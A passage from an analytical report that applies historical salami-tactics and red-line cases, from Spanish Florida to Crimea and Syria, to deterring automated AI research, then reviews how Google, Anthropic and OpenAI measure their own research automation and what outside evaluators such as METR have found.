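Spain owned Florida in the early 1800s, so the line was its border with the United States. *Salami Tactics* describes how two American presidents crossed it repeatedly without a war. In 1810 James Madison sent an agent to tell the people of West Florida that they would be welcome in the Union if they broke with Spain. Rebels captured the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. In 1812 about 80 men gathered by another American agent, calling themselves "Patriots", seized a border town and Amelia Island. Madison disavowed the agent when Britain protested, but he told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back.

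American forces took Mobile in 1813 without a fight. In 1817 James Monroe, Madison's successor, sent troops to Amelia Island to remove a band of insurgents. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, who had orders to deal with the Seminoles, captured every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. Monroe rebuked him firmly enough to convince the Spanish negotiator that Jackson had acted on his own. Meanwhile John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, warned the negotiator that Spain would soon have no territory left in Florida to sell.

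Spain resisted diplomatically for years but did not go to war. Its empire in South America was collapsing, and Adams threatened to recognize the rebel republics there. The European powers had agreed in October 1818 to refuse Spain military aid. In the previous section's model, Spain would have lost far more by retaliating than Florida was worth, with little chance of recovering it. Spain ceded the territory in 1819.

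In return, Spain got the kind of precise boundary that advocates of red lines want. It ran to the Pacific, and the United States promised to stay out of Texas. Six years later Adams, by then president, told his envoy in newly independent Mexico to ask about moving the line. The United States annexed Texas in 1845 and went on to take the land as far as California. The boundary was clear, but neither Spain nor Mexico was strong enough to enforce it.

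### Georgia and Ukraine, 2008–2014

Russia's moves against Georgia and Ukraine crossed recognized borders that the United States supported but had no treaty obligation to defend. Russia spent years preparing for its move against Georgia. It subsidized the separatist government of South Ossetia, a Georgian region, and handed out Russian passports there. In August 2008, separatist attacks provoked Georgia's president into an assault on the region, and Russia used the assault to justify an invasion. Within five days it had detached South Ossetia and a second region, Abkhazia. Russian forces later moved the border fences further into Georgia, occasionally and at night.

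President Bush flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little else. His defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that the United States had spent 45 years avoiding a military confrontation with Russia and that he saw no reason to change that approach.

In February 2014, after protests overthrew Ukraine's pro-Russian president, soldiers in unmarked uniforms occupied Crimea's parliament, airports and military bases and set up checkpoints between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine. Putin called them local self-defence groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops, and only later admitted that Russian servicemen had been involved. He made similar denials when armed men seized government buildings in eastern Ukraine.

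The response was stronger this time. President Obama ruled out war, but the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in stages, and the G8 suspended Russia. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion. Maass thinks Putin expected some punishment, though probably less than he got, and went ahead because he valued Crimea highly and nobody was likely to take it back. Maass's model includes this case, in which a state acts despite foreseeing retaliation.

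One reason for the difference between 2008 and 2014 is that the second move revealed a pattern. It also threatened other countries in the region, some of them NATO members. In 2016 NATO decided to send battalions to Poland and the three Baltic states, partly recreating the trip-wire in West Berlin. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman says that trip-wires are often the best tool against faits accomplis and that a clear declaration of policy is "no panacea". He warns that sending the troops can itself be a provocation. None of these responses returned Crimea to Ukraine.

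### China in the South China Sea

Florida and Crimea changed hands through armed seizures. China has mostly avoided even that much force in the South China Sea, where several states claim the same reefs and islands. Its campaign there is a leading example of what Mazarr, in a 2015 monograph, calls a gray-zone strategy. A government using such a strategy wants to change part of the international order, is willing to do so gradually, and uses tools such as coast guards, fishing fleets and propaganda that stay below the threshold for a military response. The line in this case was legal as well as military, because the UN Charter entitles a state to defend itself against an "armed attack", and sending in a fishing boat or an oil rig is hard to describe as one.

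In 2012 China established a settlement on Woody Island in the Paracels and pressured Philippine forces at Scarborough Reef until they withdrew for lack of resources. The next year it merged five civilian maritime agencies into a single coast guard. In 2014 the state oil company sent a rig to waters near the Paracels. Meanwhile, China was pouring millions of tonnes of sand and concrete onto submerged reefs in the Spratlys to make artificial islands. A Chinese general, Zhang Zhaozhong, described a "cabbage strategy", in which layers of fishing boats, enforcement ships and warships surround an island. Whenever the regional reaction became too strong, China scaled back, sometimes for a year or more.

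Other states in the region strengthened their maritime forces, worked together more and aligned themselves more closely with the United States, but nobody removed the islands. According to Mazarr, responses to such campaigns tend to be weak because no government wants a ruinous war over an infantry platoon on a rocky outpost, and because coalitions find it even harder than single states to decide how much each step matters.

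He nevertheless thinks the strategy has a built-in weakness. A gray-zone campaign can be strong enough to achieve something important or quiet enough to escape an effective response, but probably not both. He predicted that growing resistance would prevent China from dominating the contest in the long run. Elsewhere in the monograph, he writes that China had never provoked enough resistance to stop its advance, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction. An international tribunal ruled against most of China's maritime claims in 2016, but China rejected the ruling and kept the islands. His argument seems to explain why such gains provoke resistance better than it predicts whether they will fail.

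Mazarr calls his evidence provisional, since the Chinese moves might be unconnected actions rather than one strategy. China's neighbours faced much the same uncertainty at the time, because they had to decide how to respond to each move before they could know whether it belonged to a plan.

### Syria's chemical weapons

The American warning to Syria concerned chemical weapons rather than territory, and its terms were looser. In August 2012 Obama said the movement or use of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons would be a red line that would change his calculations. He did not specify an amount or say how he would respond.

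Over the following months, reports emerged of small chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale, but it wanted firmer evidence before acting. By June the White House had concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times and killed 100 to 150 people, and it promised the opposition military support. This response was modest, and the attacks continued.

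On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed many hundreds of people. The American government estimated 1,429 deaths, and other estimates were lower. Obama decided on a military strike but asked Congress to approve it first, and approval looked doubtful. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to join the treaty banning chemical weapons and give up its stockpile. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tonnes it had declared.

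Syria gave up a large arsenal when an attack seemed possible, so the critics who often cite the episode as proof of an empty threat are only partly right. But from spring 2014 onward, international investigators found that chlorine had probably been used as a weapon. Chlorine has ordinary uses, such as treating water, so the disarmament plan had not required Syria to give it up, although using it as a weapon is illegal. A UN-backed inquiry later blamed government forces for several of the chlorine attacks. These attacks killed far fewer people than the one on Ghouta and brought no American military response.

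The United States struck a Syrian air base in April 2017, after a sarin attack killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. A year later it joined Britain and France in striking three sites after a chlorine attack killed dozens in Douma. Several things had changed by then, including the U.S. president, so the scale of the attacks cannot fully explain the response. Still, the pattern matters for any red line that depends on a definition. Syria stayed below the line at first by keeping its attacks small, and later by switching to chlorine, which the agreement had let it keep.

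### Western arms for Ukraine

The democracies have also taken small steps. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. That September, his foreign ministry said that supplying Ukraine with longer-range American missiles would cross a red line and make the United States a party to the war.

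Western governments first sent Ukraine shoulder-fired missiles, then artillery. The United States sent precision rocket launchers in the summer of 2022, on condition that Ukraine did not fire them into Russia. Germany and the United States promised modern tanks in January 2023. Britain supplied cruise missiles that May, the United States sent longer-range ballistic missiles in the autumn, and F-16 fighters arrived in 2024. That year, the United States also allowed Ukraine to use American weapons against targets just inside Russia, and by November it had extended this permission to the longer-range missiles.

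Russia did not attack a NATO country in response to any of these deliveries. After the November decision it published a looser doctrine for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of ballistic missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia most likely held back because no single delivery was worth a war with a nuclear-armed alliance, the same kind of reasoning that had stopped the United States from fighting over Crimea.

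The warnings still had some effect. Western governments debated each kind of weapon for months and attached conditions to its use. They also refused to send troops into combat or enforce a no-fly zone. Russia failed to prevent the increases in aid but probably made them smaller and slower, and it had time to adapt to each. Western leaders went slowly largely because they feared Russia's reaction, which is not the motive usually attributed to a state using salami tactics. Ukraine wanted the weapons at once and regarded the slow pace as a failure.

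### When small steps led to war

In other cases the defending state eventually fought. The best known is Germany's expansion before the Second World War. Britain and France accepted the remilitarization of the Rhineland in 1936, the annexation of Austria in 1938 and, later that year, the transfer of the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. When German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, Hitler could no longer claim that he only wanted to unite German speakers. Within weeks Britain promised to defend Poland, and it declared war when Germany invaded in September.

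In the terms of the earlier model, Britain had raised its estimate of the losses still to come. Poland was no easier to defend than Czechoslovakia had been, and arguably harder, but the British government now expected Hitler to continue, so it expected to lose more by accepting another step. Mazarr points out that Britain and France could not convince Hitler of this change, because he had seen them back down so often that he discounted their new promise. Mazarr imagines Russia taking 150 small steps in Ukraine and asks how anyone could persuade it that the 151st would be different. Britain and France's late shift from tolerance to resistance led to a war that neither wanted.

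Before the Korean War, the United States seems not to have known where its own red line was. In January 1950 the American secretary of state described a defensive perimeter in Asia that did not include South Korea. Mazarr reads the invasion that June much as Schelling did, as a probe that its planners hoped would go unanswered. But Truman sent troops, and American defence spending rose sharply. The invasion was much too large to pass for a minor incident, and officials in Washington saw it as a test of American commitments elsewhere.

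The Falkland Islands suggest another reason small steps can fail. In 1976 Argentina quietly set up a base on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island in the South Atlantic. Britain protested but left the base in place. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falklands, expecting Britain to accept this too, according to The National Interest. But the Falklands had a British population, and the Argentine garrison was on islands that a navy could cut off and an army could retake. Britain retook them within about ten weeks and then removed the base on Southern Thule.

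In these wars, the defender retaliated after a large, public step, and in Poland's case also after changing its expectations of what would come next. Retaliation also depends heavily on whether force can restore the earlier position, as it could in the Falklands. These conditions were less fully met in Florida and the South China Sea. In Crimea the step was large, and Western governments punished it, but they could not have reversed it without a war against Russia.

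### From territory to laboratories

Altman could compile his list because a change in who controls a town leaves witnesses and usually a diplomatic protest. Outsiders have no equivalent record of automation in AI research. Syria is probably the closest parallel among the cases here, because the red line concerned an activity rather than a place. The attacks there left victims and soil samples, but the American government still needed months to reach a firm conclusion about the smaller ones, which it had to judge correctly if it wanted to stop the series early.

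A red line on AI research would leave plenty of room for the kind of substitution Syria made with chlorine. A company told to keep people in charge of its research could keep one employee to approve each experiment an AI system proposed. Its research would then fall outside the definition of intelligence recursion, even if the employee approved everything. If states prefer to seize land whose ownership is unclear, as Altman found, the unclassified range between assisted and autonomous research offers companies and governments a similar opening, even if they aren't looking for one.

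The "Patriots" in Florida and the unmarked soldiers in Crimea let governments deny involvement. Maass recommends holding states responsible for the third parties they sponsor, which would make such denials less useful. AI companies, by contrast, don't need a state sponsor, so a deterring state would have to hold its rival responsible for failing to restrain a company. That is harder to justify than holding a state responsible for soldiers it sent.

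The choice of cases also limits what history can prove. Historians write about salami tactics when somebody noticed them, so the record omits undetected steps, which are the ones most like covert research automation. This makes the tactic look less successful than it is. The record also omits governments that considered a small step but dropped it because they feared the response, which makes the tactic look more successful than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Maass selected Florida and Russia because they fitted his model closely, so they illustrate how the tactic works but are poor evidence of how often it succeeds.

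Some of this history probably applies to research automation. Governments rarely went to war over a single small step, but they often responded with lesser measures such as sanctions, arms or closer alliances. These measures hurt the states they were aimed at, but in most cases left the change in place. If governments responded to research automation in the same way, a developing state might be penalized for each advance but keep it. A deterring state would also be most likely to act after something large and public, as Britain and the United States did, even if the decisive change had happened earlier, unnoticed, in a laboratory.

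The arms deliveries to Ukraine are slightly more encouraging for the deterring state, since Russia's warnings appear to have slowed the deliveries even though they could not prevent them. But the governments sending the weapons knew that each delivery might provoke Russia, and they paused to see how it reacted. An AI company has no comparable reason to pause unless its own government tells it that a foreign state is tracking its steps.

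## What the laboratories report about their own automation

Most public evidence about automation inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves, and each measures something different. Google has made a series of announcements about how much of its code AI writes, which The Decoder collected in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, covers code, experiments and a staff survey. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mainly covers how its researchers use agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results.

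| Company | What the figure counts | Readings | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | New code that AI generates and engineers approve | 25% (October 2024), 50% (autumn 2025), 75% (April 2026) | Covers the whole company, not just AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes left almost entirely to agents | 7.5% (April 2026), 11.9% (September 2026) | Press accounts define the category differently |
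| Anthropic | Lines of merged code written by its Claude models | Low single digits (before February 2025), over 80% (May 2026) | Counts lines, not hours of work |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026), 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time for each day of human work in the research organization | Below 1 day (before June 2026), 3.1 days (mid-August 2026) | Running time is not useful output |

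### Google

Google's 75 percent figure covers everything its programmers produce, most of which presumably has nothing to do with training AI models. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said that AI had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's projects. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper on how companies control changes to their software, warns that the two figures don't measure the same thing.

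Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also said that agents and engineers had completed a complicated code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) notes that claims like this are almost impossible to check. Google also chose the example, so it is weak evidence of the speedup on an average project.

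Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a new version of its Gemini model, gives the much lower figure of 11.9 percent. Both figures can be true, because AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code while people stayed involved in most of the changes.

Press accounts disagree on what the 11.9 percent covers. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, describes it as the share of pull requests handed over entirely to an agent. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can examine before accepting it. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, from Turkey, describes changes with very little human intervention, and 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, uses a similar phrase. A change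 on which the agent needed one short correction would fit the second description but not the first. In either case, a person checks every change before release.

The accounts also differ on the other 88 percent. iXBT says these changes needed human edits, while Tamindir says they needed human direction or a direct contribution. Tamindir's category is wider because it would include a change that an engineer specified in detail and an agent then wrote without help.

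Two readings five months apart are also a poor basis for a forecast. The share will reach half in about spring 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, but around the beginning of 2028 if it keeps growing by the same proportion. A deterring state that wanted to act at the halfway mark could not tell from these figures whether it had a little over a year or more than three years left.

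According to iXBT, DeepMind also combined 92 tests into an index to see whether the pace of Gemini's improvement had changed. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, which is about 30 percent faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributes to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI. DeepMind also surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, and concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end. People still played the main part in choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

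Google's leaders sounded more enthusiastic. In a video released the same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, because Gemini models already help to create their successors. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run DeepMind since August, credited such methods with speeding up the lab's work, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves*. Google had just released four Gemini models in seven weeks, but the number of releases is a weak measure of research speed because the models serve different purposes, such as faster answers or more advanced research.

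Kavukcuoglu also disclosed that in some parts of DeepMind's research, models now test hypotheses, build and train trial models and evaluate the results themselves, which is closer to what MAIM's supporters fear. Agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run experiments, and DeepMind expects that part to grow. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), which reports this, adds that no automatic process yet produces the next Gemini, but gives no percentage. As RAND noted, laboratories do not systematically report that percentage, and the share of AI-written code is no substitute for it.

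### Anthropic

Anthropic attributes over 80 percent of the code merged into its main codebase to Claude, counting only lines it can trace to the model. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The published figure may be slightly low because the company's tracking has gaps and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other software rather than from people.

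The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra work is also work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

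To try to get around this problem, Anthropic surveyed 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. It asked how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

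Anthropic also asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The task stayed the same, so comparing the models' results is informative. However, the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training.

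In that exercise, people set the goal and the scoring method. In an April 2026 project, Anthropic left more to the agents and gave them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Expected scores ranged from what the weak model achieved alone to what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between these scores in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power.

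The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The problem suited agents unusually well, because they could check whether each idea had worked by looking at a single score. Many research questions have no such score, and somebody has to decide what would count as an answer.

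Anthropic has also tested that kind of judgment. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which had been shown how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent the following April. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent. Claude therefore seems to be getting better at spotting poor research decisions, but it is still some way from consistently making good ones.

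### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates different kinds of research and development work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale has six automation levels, or ALs. The descriptions here draw on Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*:

| Level | Who does the work | Anthropic's work in August 2026 |
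|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involvement | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1 and AL2 | People, with lesser degrees of AI help than at AL3 | Included above |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Roughly two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously, with no person involved | None |

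A reader who knows only the headline figure could misunderstand the word "leads". At AL4 a person still decides that the task is worth doing, gives the instruction and supervises the work. At AL5 the AI system would also have to notice the problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution and put it into use. If all of a laboratory's research reached AL5, it would be fully automated by this report's definition. A laboratory could have every task at AL4 and still fall short of an intelligence recursion, even if its supervisors rarely intervened.

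Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Claude also judged the research suggestions described above, and it judges whether programming sessions succeed. A model can rate far more records than a team of people could read, but any bias in its judgment could affect all of these results.

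The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months may partly reflect where the AL4 boundary lies, even though it looks like a jump that could serve as a trigger. If many tasks in February were just short of AL4, steady improvement in Claude could have carried a large number of them over in a few months, just as a steady rise in students' marks can produce a sudden rise in passes if most students had been just below the pass mark. The index would then show an abrupt change even though the human help each task needed had fallen smoothly.

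Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. It plans to publish such figures regularly. More readings would help show whether the rise continues, provided the company keeps the same method and rater, or re-rates the old records whenever it changes either.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September it said that, by its own measurements, it had one. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. Under this definition, the intern is clearly on the AI-assisted side of MAIM's distinction, because people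 still direct the work.

Over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, and four to eight hours is much less than the few days in the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July.

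At the beginning of the year, the median OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

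eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 days of agent time for each day of human work measures how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, not how many people they could replace. If a researcher starts four agents on the same bug and keeps one result, all four add to the running time.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research devised by Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Planning will always look small by that measure, since a decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of tokens. Token counts could therefore miss an important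 handover of decisions to agents. OpenAI says separately that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the company's main internal channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to have replaced some of the help that colleagues used to give, although nobody had set a target for that.

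OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would work under human supervision. According to iXBT, some specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the firm Gladstone AI for its October report that full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months unless governments slowed it down. These are personal forecasts, and they are hard to reconcile with the amount of human help OpenAI's agents still needed over the summer.

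### Why a share is not a speed-up

A company can automate a large share of its work and still move only a little faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 30 hours of coding. If coding becomes 8 times faster, those 30 hours shrink to 3.75. The other 70 hours are unchanged, so the project takes 73.75 hours and goes about 1.36 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 70 hours and go only about 1.43 times faster.

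Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI does its share of the work instantly, the second term disappears and the speedup reaches its limit of 1/(1 − *s*). Here *s* is AI's share of the time that the work used to take. The companies publish AI's share of code, changes or tasks, which can be very different from its share of the time.

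| Share of the work done instantly | Hours left out of 100 | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 75% | 25 | 4 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

Equal increases in the automated share of research therefore raise the limit on its speed by very unequal amounts. If each of the 20 slices in the earlier salami example stood for five percentage points of research work, the first would raise the limit by about 5 percent and the nineteenth would double it.

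If coding is again 30 percent of the work and AI writes its share of the code instantly, Google's whole job could go at most 1.08 times as fast with 25 percent AI-written code, 1.18 times with 50 percent, and 1.29 times with 75 percent. Tripling the share therefore raised the limit by less than a fifth. The 30 percent is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how DeepMind could have AI write most of its code and still not find a clear acceleration in its research.

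The formula can also test a claimed speed-up. For Anthropic's staff to produce four times as much of the same work, AI would have to remove at least three-quarters of the hours it used to take. But in February, a month before the survey, Claude led under 1 percent of the company's research and development. Nearly all of the saving would have had to come from tasks that people were still directing closely, or from a very rapid change between February and the survey. Savings that large are possible, but the comparison gives some reason to agree with Anthropic that the true speed-up was smaller.

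The August index is no better as a guide to speed. Suppose it measures shares of working time, with 26 percent at AL4, 64 percent at AL3 and the remaining 10 percent unchanged. If AI makes AL4 work 5 times as fast and AL3 work 1.5 times as fast, the work as a whole goes about 1.7 times as fast. If AL4 work takes no time and AL3 work goes twice as fast, the overall speedup is about 2.4 times. A deterring state that saw only the index could not tell a laboratory in the first case from one in the second.

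Amdahl's law is based on a fixed mix of work, but in practice people do more of whatever has become easier. A laboratory might run many small experiments where it once ran a few carefully chosen ones, and learn more as a result. Its gain would then be larger than the formula predicts, though probably smaller than the increase in its output, because the extra experiments are likely to be less valuable than the first ones.

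Anthropic found that once engineers produced more code, human review became the bottleneck, so it now also has Claude check proposed changes. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Automating the checks relieves the bottleneck, but it also removes some of the human involvement that separates assisted research from autonomous research.

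Computing power may be the main limit on how much automation speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for the staff's work and four spent waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff's work 20 times faster, the six weeks shrink to about two days, but the project still takes 4.3 weeks, which is only 2.3 times faster. Automating the staff's work completely would raise this to 2.5 times. Automating the last of the staff's work therefore adds little in this example, although it would matter most if Amdahl's law were applied to the staff's hours alone.

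Whether a deterring state can safely wait for the last few steps therefore depends partly on how scarce chips are. OpenAI says computing power already limits its progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents don't explain all of the increase. On the other hand, better researchers waste fewer experiments, and AI systems that write more efficient training code get more out of the same chips. Anthropic's 52-fold result suggests that this is possible on a small scale, but doesn't show how much computing power the company could save on its largest training runs.

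### What the companies gain from the numbers

All three companies sell AI systems that write code, so reporting that AI writes a high share of their own code is good advertising. Google also has to justify its parent company Alphabet's investment of about $205 billion in 2026, which worries some investors. Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for Google's recent progress while describing how it had caught up with its rivals.

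OpenAI had publicly promised to build an automated research intern by a deadline. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result. The claim may still be true, and OpenAI did publish the intervention rate, which makes the achievement look smaller. But a company that could choose its own definition was always likely to meet its deadline.

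Employees also have incentives to raise the share of code written by AI. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases. Meta wanted 65 percent of the engineers in some teams to write more than three-quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. An engineer with a target like that may ask an agent for a change that would have been quicker to type, which raises the share of AI-written code but slows the work. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to inflate the count.

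Other incentives come from politics. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that the index appeared during a debate over slowing AI down. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulation and a broader slowdown. A steep rise in the index supports his case. A company has the opposite incentive in its safety report, where a large speed-up might count against it under its own safety thresholds. That may help explain why Google's co-founder and its safety report described the same model so differently in the same week, though the report also addressed a narrower question and drew on some data.

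A foreign threat would give companies another reason to report low numbers. If a deterring state announced that it would act once AI led half of a rival laboratory's research, the laboratory could have its staff give more detailed instructions on some tasks. The work would then count as collaboration, and the laboratory would lose little speed. It could also stop publishing the index, since publication is voluntary. OpenAI wants governments to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor key metrics from inside the company. Either measure would make it harder to reclassify work quietly, although a rival government might not trust evaluators the company had chosen.

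## What outside measurements show

No rival government has inspectors inside the leading AI laboratories, so a deterring state must rely on what outsiders can measure. Anyone can test a released model, and researchers can run experiments on the people who use it. In autumn 2026, one outside group also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

### Tests of released models

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. It gives the model many tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 5 hours and 20 minutes. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a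 fifth.

The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, which is always much shorter. Metavert's explainer *METR Benchmarking* calls it the more useful figure for deciding how much work to hand over without review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) puts the best model's 80 percent horizon in March at 1 hour and 10 minutes. Models would therefore cross a red line at "tasks that take a working day" on quite different dates depending on how reliable they had to be.

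In January, METR increased its number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By spring, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR regards its measurements beyond that length as unreliable. METR described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. It ran out of hard enough tasks at about the time companies began to report handing large parts of their research to AI.

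Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, where it is easy to check whether an answer works. Real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback, so Chan and colleagues think test scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Outsiders also see new models late. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, found that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A government that tests only released models is therefore measuring older systems than the ones companies use internally.

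### Experiments with programmers

A test score also doesn't show how much faster a model makes the people who use it. METR measured this in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 percent longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

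AI tools have improved too much since then for the slowdown to be a guide to 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because companies rely heavily on staff surveys.

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took about 4 percent less, but both results were consistent with no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

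A trial like this needs people willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI takes over more of the work. The cleanest way to measure a speed-up may therefore disappear when a deterring state most needs it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR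 accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

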